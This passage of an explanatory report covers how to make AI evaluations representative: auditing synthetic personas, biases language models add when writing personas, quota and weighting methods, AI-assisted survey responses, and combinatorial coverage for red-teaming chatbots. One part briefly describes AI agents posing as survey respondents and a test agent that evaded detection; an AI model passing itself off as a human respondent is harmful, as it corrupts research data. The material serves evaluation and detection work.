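All of these distances are small. If the personas treated sex, age and province as independent, their distance from the April 2026 register would be 5.2 points even with perfect marginals. The personas probably do well here because Korea publishes counts for these three attributes together, and NVIDIA doesn't list them among its independence assumptions.

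Most of the gap between 1.81 and 0.56 points comes from the register's date. People aged 70 and over make up 15.2% of the personas, which matches their share of registered adults in January 2025, but that share had risen to 16.3% by April 2026. Over those 15 months the register changed by 1.60 points, more than twice the personas' distance from it at the start.

The distance also depends on how the population is defined. The register includes Koreans who live abroad, while the census counts people where they live. When Song and Hong added foreign residents to the 2024 census figures, the distance rose from 0.56 to 1.42 points. A team testing a chatbot for everyone in Korea would therefore start with a larger error than a team testing it only for Korean citizens.

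The figure of 0.56 is the most favorable one, because it comes from the closest of the sources they tried. Still, it would be hard to improve on, since a million people drawn at random from that census would typically differ from it by 0.45 to 0.57 points through chance alone.

Raking mainly corrected for the data being out of date. The adjustments were small, with weights between 0.91 and 1.09, and left 0.73 points of error in how the attributes combine. Weighting each cell separately removes that error too, and Song and Hong could do this because their smallest cell had 246 records. If age were split into single years, there would be 2,754 cells, 25 of them empty, and the distance before raking would be 4.2 points.

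None of this holds for occupation. Bae trained a simple model on the personas to predict occupation group from sex, age and education. Its predictions were 0.1 points away from the occupations of other personas, but 15.9 points away from those of 816 real workers in a Korean survey.

For the Korean personas, Song and Hong's audit supports choosing people by sex, ten-year age group and province together. Bae's audit supports combining first name with birth year and sex. Its support for combining sex with marital status is weaker, because one comparison found the share of unmarried people 9.3 points too low and another found it only 2 to 3 points too low. Any combination of occupation with sex or field of study needs correcting before it is used to choose people, and so does military service. Neither audit covers small districts or the combination of marital status, sex and age.

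Weighting can sometimes correct the proportions. To reduce women's share of machine operators from 29% to 10%, a team would give each of those women a weight of about a third and each man about 1.3. The share of soldiers among young men is harder to correct, because raising it from 1.1% to 15% would require counting each soldier about 13 times, and roughly 500 records would then represent all of the country's young conscripts. Bae recommends the personas for trying out prompts and stress-testing software, but not for estimating anything about the Korean population.

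### Correct attributes don't guarantee realistic answers

A simulated survey's result would be off by at most 1.81 points if the personas in every cell answered a yes/no question exactly as real people in that cell would. Song and Hong state this assumption and warn that it may not hold. Other researchers have found several ways it fails.

One is that a language model adds opinions of its own as it fills in a character. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started with age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data that record them together. They then had models add more and more detail:

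- income, education and occupation, chosen from fixed lists
- political affiliation, leisure interests and other personal details, in the model's own words
- a free description of the whole person

They made about a million personas with six open-weight models and had models vote as these personas in American presidential elections. The personas with only census attributes came closest to the real results. The more of a persona a model had written, the more the vote shifted towards the Democrats. In one simulation of the 2024 election, the Democrats won every state. The shift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had presumably seen those results in training.

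The attributes in the first version had the right proportions, so the skew must have come from the models. Li and colleagues found that the descriptions became more positive as the models added detail, with a lot about family, community and pride and very little about hardship, which may be one reason for the skew. One other model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less skewed. But a team testing a medical chatbot should be wary of patients who are all cheerful and well supported.

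Simulated members of a group can also be too similar. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), whose work Song and Hong cite, found that language models make groups look less varied than they are. Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes to a question, and the model gives each persona the group's most likely answer. Every persona then answers yes, so even thousands of different profiles amount to one composite persona for that question.

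This is a particular problem for anyone studying combinations of attributes. Song and Hong also cite Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), who found that differences between real people build up as attributes combine, while one or two attributes dominate the answers of simulated people. A pilot that used simulated users to look for interactions between attributes could therefore miss some that exist among real users.

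### Do better personas give better answers?

A detailed persona is worth having only if it does better than a crude one. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) compared the two on five American surveys. The crude persona was a single fact in the prompt, such as "You are Male". To create each detailed persona, a language model read one person's film reviews, shopping history or answers to a different survey, then wrote the persona and guessed the person's demographics. The researchers used 30 detailed personas for each demographic group.

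On three of the five surveys, none of these outside sources beat the single fact. In the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, answers generated from the single fact had an average total variation distance of 15.1 points from the real ones, compared with 16.3 for shopping histories and 16.9 for film reviews. These distances are about eight times the Korean figure of 1.81 points, which suggests that the answers are the larger source of error, although the two aren't directly comparable because the Korean figure measures attributes rather than answers.

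Part of the problem was that the model often guessed people's demographics wrongly, which put some personas in the wrong group. Assigning personas by people's real demographics improved the results in all 12 comparisons. Personas also worked better when they were written from the same survey used to test them. Lee and colleagues wrote personas from 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. In three runs, these personas beat the single fact by 2.0, 0.8 and 1.6 points. The gain is small, and the method requires most of the survey to have been run already. Lee and colleagues also tested only groups defined by one attribute, so the results don't show whether the personas get combinations right.

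Relevant information seems to help more than extra detail. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further by choosing traits relevant to each question. Its software searches a database of 11,638 studies of human behaviour, picks three traits that researchers have linked to the outcome, and assigns them to people according to their demographics. For a test of whether people can spot false headlines, one such trait is cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first answer.

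They compared the results with real people's answers on three tasks. These are the average errors with GPT-5.2:

| Task | Demographics only | With task-specific traits |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting false headlines (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.257 | 0.216 |
| Support for reducing income differences (scores from 1 to 5) | 0.812 | 0.832 |
| Software developers' views on AI tools | 0.248 | 0.217 |

Adding the traits made simulations of how people judge headlines more accurate for all three models that Ye and colleagues tested, but results on income differences were mixed. With demographics alone, GPT-5.2's simulated people scored about 25 points too high on a 100-point scale at spotting false headlines, presumably because the model has more information than the people it simulates. Adding the traits cut this error to about 12 points. Simulated patients could also be too well informed, which would make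 their questions too easy for a medical chatbot.

The method depends less on published research than its description suggests. The software reads only titles and abstracts, which rarely report exact distributions or the strength of an effect, so a language model estimates many of these values. Ye and colleagues also describe the project as a work in progress.

Another approach is to choose personas by how they answer questions. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had a model write more than 160,000 personas from people's blogs and social media posts. A model then took a personality test as each persona, and the researchers selected 5,000 personas whose answers together resembled those of about a million real people.

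On three other questionnaires, the selected personas had an error of 0.226, averaged over four measures of distance, compared with 0.337 for the best existing set and 0.441 for Nemotron. But 5,000 personas picked at random from the same pool had an error of 0.239, so about nine tenths of the improvement over the best existing set came from writing personas from real people's posts, and only a tenth came from the selection.

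The selected personas still didn't combine traits realistically. The correlations between their five personality traits were off by an average of 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.80 for Nemotron's. Matching a particular population was also difficult. When Hu and colleagues adapted the personas to American teenagers, one measure of error fell by 72%, but for adults in East Asia, North America and Western Europe it fell by only 5% to 10%.

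A chatbot team can check how realistic its personas are if it has real messages from users whose relevant attributes it knows. In the invented pilot of the medical chatbot, people with beginner's English and no medical knowledge received harmful answers 22% of the time. Suppose those conversations used real messages, and 500 model-written messages for personas with the same two attributes lead to harmful answers only 10% of the time. The personas probably write too well or know too much, and adding thousands more won't fix that. The team could show the model some of the real messages as examples, have it write new ones, and compare the failure rates again using real messages the model hasn't seen.

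## Recruiting and weighting real people

In 1926, Italian officials were about to destroy the family records from the 1921 census, and the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to save about 15% of them for research that nobody had planned yet. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that their combined averages on seven variables, including the birth rate, matched the national averages.

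The seven averages matched, but *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) reports that the averages of other variables were often far off. The distributions were even further off, including those of the seven variables Gini and Galvani had used.

Neyman pointed out that estimating from matched districts works only if the quantity being studied has a linear relationship with the matched variables. He plotted the districts' mean income against their birth rates, and the relationship was far from linear. A composite user built from averages can give the wrong failure rate for the same reason.

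Gini and Galvani had rejected a random draw because 29 random districts had only about an 8% chance of coming close to the national mean income. Neyman blamed the size of the districts, some of which had about a million people. He compared drawing a few large units to making a single £100 bet instead of a hundred £1 bets, which would rarely win or lose more than £20 in total. He advised dividing the country into *strata*, or groups of units, and drawing many small units at random from each. Gini and Galvani could have treated each district as a stratum and drawn at random from its 40 or so communes. By the same logic, an evaluator who recruits 300 people from three online forums has a sample closer to three independent draws than to 300.

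Neyman also objected to choosing typical units within a stratum. Investigators in Bulgaria had divided about 5,000 villages into 28 strata, then favoured villages whose farms resembled those of the whole stratum. He noted that this would distort any estimate of how much villages vary.

Part of the Italian idea survives in a modern version of balanced sampling that *Sample survey theory and methods* describes. This method draws a sample at random while keeping its estimates of chosen totals close to their known values. Statisticians use it for business surveys in Europe, especially in France.

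### 18 totals and 480 cells

In a *probability sample*, every member of the target population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The team doesn't need to know which attributes matter, because a random draw gets every combination right on average, including combinations that nobody thought to check. A chatbot company can draw a probability sample from its list of accounts.

If a company invites 20,000 randomly chosen users and 1,000 take part, the panel may not be a random sample, because people choose whether to respond. *Sample representation in the social sciences* argues that true randomness is an unrealistic standard and that researchers should use explicit models to assess and improve imperfect samples.

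Most AI projects recruit from *opt-in panels*, which almost anyone with internet access can join. Recruiters usually set a quota for each group and stop accepting people from that group once it is full. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes a 2010 task force of pollsters that found such samples "generally less accurate than probability samples". A second task force, in 2013, said these samples had often done well in election polls, but that the evidence was less clear for surveys covering many subjects.

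Suppose a team wants to recruit 1,000 people across two sexes, four age groups, five ethnic groups, four levels of education and three types of area. That makes 2 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 480 cells, or about two people per cell. Even if every cell were equally common, a random draw of 1,000 people would leave about 60 cells empty.

Separate quotas control only 2 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 totals. Only 13 of these are independent, because the totals for each of the five attributes must add up to 1,000. The joint distribution has 479 independent numbers, so very different panels can meet all 18 targets, and the recruiter will tend to end up with the one that is easiest to fill.

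An *interlocked quota* sets a target for a combination of attributes. Interlocking all five attributes would create 480 targets, many of them for less than one person, so a team has to choose which ones to interlock.

### Which combinations to interlock

Suppose 30% of the medical chatbot's users are 60 or over and 60% have no degree. A team recruits 1,000 people with separate quotas for age and education. Older people with degrees are easier to find on the panel, so the recruiter fills the quota for older people mostly with them.

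| | Users, per 1,000 | Recruits | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and over, no degree | 210 | 90 | 40% |
| 60 and over, degree | 90 | 210 | 10% |
| Under 60, no degree | 390 | 510 | 10% |
| Under 60, degree | 310 | 190 | 10% |

The panel has 300 older people and 600 people without a degree, as planned. Its harmful-answer rate is 12.7%, but the true rate is 16.3%. The interaction between age and education is 30 points, and the panel's share of older non-graduates is 12 percentage points too low, so the error is 30 × 0.12 = 3.6 points. If the interaction were 3 points, the same panel would be off by only 0.36 points, and interlocking the quotas would hardly be worth the effort.

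The best candidates are combinations of traits that showed a large interaction in a pilot and whose frequency in the panel is likely to be wrong. The team also needs a decent estimate of how common each combination is among users.

The team can save work by merging categories. In this example, one extra target (210 older people without a degree) is enough, because the other three cells then follow from the totals. If all four age groups and all four levels of education matter, interlocking them takes 16 targets averaging about 60 people. Adding separate quotas for sex, ethnicity and area brings the total to 26 targets, compared with 480 if all five variables were interlocked.

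### Three ways to weight the same panel

If the team has already recruited the wrong mix, it can still correct the result. The simplest method is *poststratification*, which gives each person a weight equal to their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Each older non-graduate gets a weight of 210/90, or 2.33, and each older graduate gets 90/210, or 0.43. The younger groups get 0.76 and 1.63. These weights produce the correct rate, 16.3%.

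Raking would not have helped here, because the sample already matches the separate totals for age and education. Every weight would stay at 1 and the estimate at 12.7%. The weights also stay the same whenever a team fills separate quotas and then rakes to the same totals. The team can instead rake to the joint table of age by education, which for these two attributes is the same as poststratification.

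Poststratification runs into trouble when cells are small. Suppose the team also wants to weight the older non-graduates by area, and has only four recruits in rural areas:

| Older people without a degree | Users, per 1,000 | Recruits | Harmful answers among recruits | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 90 | 60 | 35% | 36% |
| Town | 60 | 26 | 46% | 43% |
| Rural | 60 | 4 | 75% | 45% |
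| All, weighted by users | 210 | 90 | 50% | 41% |

Poststratification gives each of the four rural recruits a weight of 15. If one more or one fewer of them had received a harmful answer, the estimate for all older non-graduates would have changed by about 7 points.

*Multilevel regression with poststratification*, or MRP, replaces the raw rates with estimates from a multilevel model before weighting them. The model uses partial pooling, which pulls each cell's estimate toward the group's average, and pulls harder when the cell has fewer people. The last column assumes that the true rates of the three areas have a standard deviation of 10 points. A cell's own rate then gets a weight of n / (n + 24), and the group's average of 40% gets the rest. The rural cell has 4 recruits, so its own rate gets a weight of 4/28, or 14%, and its estimate is 0.14 × 75 + 0.86 × 40 = 45%. One rural recruit's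 result now changes the estimate for the whole group by less than 2 points.

A full model would also use sex, ethnicity and the answers of everyone else on the panel, and it can produce an estimate for a cell with no recruits. But like other partial pooling, MRP makes an unusual cell look more ordinary. The team also needs to know how many users are in every cell. It must fit a new model for each question, so MRP suits an evaluation with one main failure rate better than a survey with fifty questions.

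### What oversampling costs

Weights make a panel less precise, because the result depends heavily on a few people. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is each person's weight. For the 1,000 recruits weighted by age and education, the effective sample size is 750. Without the weights it would be 1,000, but the estimate would be 3.6 points too low.

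Sometimes a team makes a panel uneven on purpose. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users and the team wants to know how often the chatbot fails for that group as well as overall. The table shows the 95% margins of error for a panel of 1,000 if the chatbot fails about 20% of the time for everyone.

| Recruits from the small group | Margin for the group | Effective sample size | Margin for all users |
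|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (proportional) | ±11.1 points | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 973 | ±2.5 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 877 | ±2.6 points |
| 300 | ±4.5 points | 771 | ±2.8 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | 552 | ±3.3 points |

Increasing a group's sample from 50 to 200 people halves its margin of error and barely reduces the precision of the overall estimate, so the first few hundred recruits are well worth adding. The team still has to weight the overall rate.

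Oversampling can even improve the overall estimate. Neyman showed that the best number to draw from each stratum is proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. Suppose the chatbot fails half the time for the 5% group and 1% of the time for everyone else. The standard deviations are then about 50 and 10 points, and the best panel takes 21% of its members from the 5% group. With 1,000 people, this panel is as precise as a proportional panel of about 1,530. The formula for effective sample size gives 867 because it assumes that every group varies equally.

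To use this rule, the team has to know roughly where the failures are, which a pilot can show. Neyman warned that sampling based on a wrong guess can be worse than proportional sampling, and recommended proportional sampling when researchers don't yet know what they will study.

*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a survey that deliberately oversampled small states. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about AI in late 2025. The target was about 1,000 people in most states and 500 in some of the smallest, including Wyoming, where a proportional sample would have had only about 90. Oversampling made it possible to publish results for every state. The national margin of error is ±0.6 points, about the same as for 27,000 equally weighted people, so weighting reduced the effective sample size by about half. Wyoming's margin of ±9.1 points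 corresponds to about 116 equally weighted people, although no state had fewer than 232 respondents.

### What weighting can't correct

An effective sample size measures only chance error. In the Pew Research Center report *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) measured bias by running the same survey with three opt-in vendors and comparing the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. Each vendor surveyed more than 10,000 people and was asked to fill the same demographic quotas.

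Before weighting, the answers were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points, and no method brought the average error below 6. Adding political variables (party, ideology, voter registration and identifying as an evangelical Christian) reduced the average error by 1.4 points more than weighting on demographics alone. More elaborate statistical methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. The choice of variables mattered most for questions related to those variables. For example, errors on political engagement fell from 22.3 points to 10.6.

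Raising the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 made almost no difference. With raking on both sets of variables, the average error was 6.3 points at either size, while the margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5. A perfectly random sample of about 40 people would have an average error of 6.3 points on questions that divide people evenly. (Real random samples suffer from people who don't answer, so the comparison flatters them.)

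Mercer and colleagues didn't test MRP. *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a reply to their study, agrees with most of it but argues that complex methods can still matter because they let researchers adjust for more variables at once.

For an AI evaluation, the missing variables are probably experience with AI and attitudes towards it. OpenAI funded several teams to test ways of gathering public input, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which went along with more enthusiasm for how models behave. In a 2026 survey of workers on Prolific, a recruitment platform, about 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly, while Pew found that only 49% of American adults use any chatbot. Most of the Prolific workers lived in Britain, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a panel can clearly match the census on age and sex and still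 have too many regular chatbot users. A team can ask recruits how often they use chatbots and weight the sample to match Pew's published totals.

### Do recruits write their own answers?

A well-chosen panel can still produce wrong answers if the recruits get a chatbot to do the work. Estimates of how often this happens range from under 1% to over 80%, mostly because researchers have used different platforms and counted different things.

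Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for software agents that complete a whole survey. They chose five tests, including hidden instructions that only a machine would read and a check for unnatural typing patterns, and tried them on 211 people in person. Only 2.4% of them failed any test, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 9% to 20% on five other platforms and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of the failures may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1.

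A study funded by Prolific found even fewer AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had earlier shown that an AI agent could pass as a survey respondent, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detector.

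More often, a person takes part but consults a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk were AI-assisted, though it had only 250 participants. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. This may indicate chatbot use, but people also copy and paste for other reasons.

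*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, and it didn't need a detector. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers by time to 712,930 tasks they had submitted. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of tasks. That 1% excludes other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. But all 408 used ChatGPT weekly, so they may have relied on it more than other workers do.

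5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted tasks. This concentration matters less for an overall average than for small cells, since one such worker could be half of a two-person cell. A chatbot that gives much the same rating whoever is using it will also shrink real differences between groups. If a tenth of the ratings in every group come from such a chatbot, a 10-point gap between groups shrinks to 9 points.

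Refusing to pay for AI-assisted work rarely deters it in practice. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted tasks, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions had clearly banned AI. More than half of the assisted tasks involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't examine. Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking workers across many tasks, and Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes. Xu and Malkin also tried asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste. These measures reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data.

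In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from online workers said they had seen AI-written answers. Of those 44, 57% excluded such answers and 14% kept them without special treatment. Excluding answers can leave quota cells short of people, so the team should recruit replacements from the same cells.

Interlocked quotas can tempt people to lie about themselves to qualify for a paid study. If 1% of a panel has the combination of traits a team wants, and 2% of everyone else would falsely claim to have it, about two thirds of the recruits will be impostors. The team can reduce this risk by choosing people based on profiles they filled in earlier, without revealing what it is looking for.

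### How AI projects have recruited people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected conversations with 21 language models and ratings of the replies for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a similar but larger dataset made for Meta. AI companies have also asked the public how models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic did this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise.

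The last column of the table shows which combinations each project says it controlled in its main description.

| Project | People | Attributes controlled | Combinations controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 from Prolific | Age, ethnicity and gender in the UK and US; region and, where possible, gender elsewhere | Each attribute within a country |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Age, gender, income, geography | None stated |
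| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries, 2,215 of them in balanced subsets | Age, gender, ethnicity | Each attribute within a country |
| Collective alignment | About 1,000 in 19 countries | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic Public Record | 51,993 Americans | Age, gender, education, race or ethnicity | Each attribute within a state |

None of these descriptions mentions controlling combinations of traits within a country, such as age and education together. Some projects may have done so, since "balanced on age, gender and ethnicity" can mean that the sample matches three separate totals or one joint table. Anyone who relies on such a dataset to represent a combination of traits should count how many people in it have that combination.

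The number of people in each cell can be small. Community Alignment's balanced subsets average 443 people per country. Dividing them by the sexes, age groups and ethnic groups from the earlier example would give 40 cells per country, with about 11 people in each. Zhang, Milli and colleagues avoid calling these subsets representative and use that word only for a separate YouGov survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, which also matched education and region.

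They also found that a model's answers often vary too little for people to express some preferences, a problem that no recruitment plan can solve. The researchers took four answers at a time from each of 21 models, and 60% to 80% of the sets had no answer that reflected traditional values or an emphasis on economic and physical security. Even a balanced panel could not have shown from those sets that some of its members wanted such an answer.

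PRISM used Prolific's samples matched to the British and American censuses. Kirk and colleagues still found some skew in these samples and partly corrected it. The whole dataset leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

The exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project couldn't control the racial makeup of its sample because the recruiting company didn't offer that option. The researchers also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. The filter is understandable, but it narrowed the target population from American adults to those who had already taken some notice of AI.

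The exercise protected people with minority opinions. Participants voted on each other's proposed rules, and software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. A rule's score was the share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other group that did, and the rules on the final list scored at least about 0.72. A rule with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.48 and be left out, however small the second group was. But the groups were based on votes, so a demographic group such as older women without degrees had this protection only if its members voted alike.

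OpenAI's participants varied widely in age, education and experience with AI, but they all had to read English, and OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria for participants introduced selection bias. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the same people's opinions into criteria for judging a model's answers. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the short version keeps up to four compatible ones per question, chosen mainly for their high average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views in the pool. An evaluator who uses it therefore depends much more on who was recruited, and should check it against the full version wherever a small group might disagree.

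## Choosing combinations for red-teaming

A red team needs at least one good test of every combination of attributes that might expose a failure, and the twentieth tester from a common group probably adds less than the first from a rare one.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers only to users with a certain combination of attributes, and a share p of its users have it. If a company picks n testers at random, this is the chance that none of them has the combination:

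chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5% and the company picks 300 testers, the chance is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. The company needs about 600 testers for a 95% chance of including at least one person with the combination. (Dividing 3 by p gives roughly the right number.)

Random selection does even worse when there are several rare combinations. If 20 different combinations each make up 0.5% of users, 300 random testers will miss four or five of them on average, and the chance of including all 20 is below 1%. A company could include them all with 20 people by recruiting one tester for each combination.

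A tester who has the combination will find the failure only if they also ask the right question. If half of the people with the combination would ask it, the company needs about 1,200 random testers for a 95% chance of finding the failure. Recruiting five testers because they have the combination would give the company a 97% chance.

### Covering every pair

Recruiting someone for every combination soon becomes impractical, since six attributes with four values each make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Software testers have the same problem with settings, and many use *pairwise testing*, in which every pair of values from different settings appears together in at least one test. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with three on-off switches. Four tests cover every pair of values: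 one with all switches off, and three that each have a different pair of switches on.

Three of those four tests would also have caught the failure in the earlier three-trait example, whereas adding one trait at a time to the composite missed it.

The next table lists nine user profiles for testing a medical chatbot, based on four attributes with three values each. There are 81 possible combinations, but nine are enough to include every pair of values from different attributes.

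| Profile | Age | English | Medical knowledge | Asking about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 35 | Fluent | None | Themselves |
| 2 | Under 35 | Intermediate | Some | An older relative |
| 3 | Under 35 | Beginner | Professional | A child |
| 4 | 35 to 59 | Fluent | Some | A child |
| 5 | 35 to 59 | Intermediate | Professional | Themselves |
| 6 | 35 to 59 | Beginner | None | An older relative |
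| 7 | 60 and over | Fluent | Professional | An older relative |
| 8 | 60 and over | Intermediate | None | A child |
| 9 | 60 and over | Beginner | Some | Themselves |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs appears exactly once, but the nine profiles cover only 36 of the 108 combinations of three values. For example, nobody in the table is over 60 with beginner's English and no medical knowledge.

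Six attributes with four values each form 15 pairs of attributes, and each of those has 16 possible pairs of values, or 240 in all. One profile covers 15 value pairs, so a team needs at least 240/15 = 16 profiles to cover them all. Some pairs have to repeat, however, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 19 as the smallest number that works, far fewer than the 4,096 possible profiles. If a team chose every value at random, 19 profiles would miss about 70 of the 240 pairs.

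Covering every combination of three values takes more tests. For ten attributes with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues say it takes 151 designed tests or more than 900 random ones. NIST's free program ACTS generates these designed tests and can leave out impossible combinations, such as a ten-year-old with professional medical knowledge.

These tables suit personas and assigned tasks better than recruitment, because a team can't assign attributes to real people. A team that already has its testers can count the pairs of values they cover, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei do in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*. The ten invented people in the opening section, sorted into three age groups, cover all 16 pairs but only 7 of the 12 full combinations. Without B, the one person for whom the medical chatbot often failed, they would cover 13 of the 16 pairs.

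### How many factors does a failure involve?

Pairwise testing works only if most failures depend on one or two factors. Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence on this from several kinds of software. The table shows what share of failures a given number of factors or fewer could trigger.

| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
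| One | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| Two or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| Three or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| Four or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

Testing every pair would therefore have missed 3% to 38% of these failures. In a sixth program, where researchers had planted the faults, it would have missed 47%. None of the failures needed more than six factors, and NIST's *Our Research Program* says the same of thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* now recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. The limit of six may partly reflect which failures people notice, since a fault that needs eight unusual conditions at once might never cause a failure.

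Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove the simple faults first, so the ones that remain involve more factors. If so, the faults left in a chatbot that has been public for a year would be harder to find. But the medical devices don't fit this explanation well, because they were already on the market and two thirds of their failures involved a single factor.

There are better reasons to doubt that the pattern applies to language models. The pattern may arise because ordinary programs rarely check many things at once. In five aircraft systems, 74% of the conditions that decided what the code did next involved one variable, and 94% involved at most two. A language model has no such list of conditions. Any word in a conversation can affect its answer, so a failure could depend on a dozen details together. Rahul and colleagues found that few pairs of identity labels interacted,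 which is mildly reassuring, but the finding covers only pairs.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. If it fails one time in five for a certain pair of attributes, a single conversation will miss the failure 80% of the time, but 14 conversations have a 96% chance of finding it. Running 14 conversations for each of 19 profiles takes 266 conversations, which is still manageable.

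Those 14 conversations should come from different writers if possible. Two people with beginner's English may write quite differently, whereas a software switch is either on or off, and models often respond more to how people write than to the group they belong to. Somebody also has to judge the answers, and raters may disagree about whether a piece of medical advice is harmful, while a software crash is obvious.

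When a model fails with a six-attribute profile, any of the 15 pairs of attributes could be responsible, or something else could be. The team can change one attribute at a time and rerun the conversations. If the failures stop when the user is made fluent in English or given medical knowledge, but continue when any other attribute is changed, the likely cause is the combination of limited English and limited medical knowledge.

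### Equal on each attribute, unequal in combination

A team with plenty of test results can search them for groups that the model treats badly. Checking one attribute at a time isn't enough. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an imaginary program that approves every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. The table assumes that the four groups are equally large.

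| Share approved | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

As with the invented raters earlier, a breakdown by either attribute alone would show no difference. The same is true of errors. If half the people in every group deserve approval, the program is wrong about half the time in every group, but the only deserving people it rejects are Black women and white men. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

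The example is extreme, but the researchers found similar, presumably milder, problems when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. Correcting a program for each attribute separately may not help. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that common methods for making programs fairer often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial gaps between groups defined by several attributes at once.

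The number of groups grows so fast that checking each one becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem that no known method always solves quickly. But ordinary prediction methods often work well enough in practice. A team can train a simple model to predict from users' attributes which conversations will go wrong. If the model predicts failures in new conversations better than chance, it has found groups that the chatbot fails more often than others.

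The new conversations are essential because a search through many groups will turn up apparent differences even when none exist. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of the time for every group, and a team runs 20 conversations in each of 100 cells. By chance alone, about four cells will show a failure rate of 25% or more, and about 12 will show no failures. Someone who saw only the four worst cells could wrongly report that the chatbot fails those groups more often.

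Evaluators can correct for this by treating the results from those four cells as provisional and testing each cell again with, say, 200 new conversations. If a cell's true rate is 10%, the new test will usually give a rate between 6% and 14%, well below 25%.

Kearns and colleagues point out that if any set of people can count as a group, any imperfect program is unfair to the people it got wrong. They therefore consider only large groups that fairly simple rules can describe. This prevents many false alarms, but it can also exclude the rare combinations a red team most wants to check.

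A red team needs the retest only for claims about groups. If the chatbot recommends a fatal dose to one tester, that is a real failure no matter how many cells the team searched. But the team can't conclude from that one answer that people like the tester are at greater risk than others.

### Who does the testing

Google DeepMind's *STAR* (2024) is an early example of choosing combinations systematically. Its software wrote instructions for human testers by filling in templates with different combinations of values, so that the testers covered the chosen area evenly instead of all trying the same few ideas. In a trial on hate speech and stereotypes, some instructions named a group defined by race or gender alone, and others a group defined by both.

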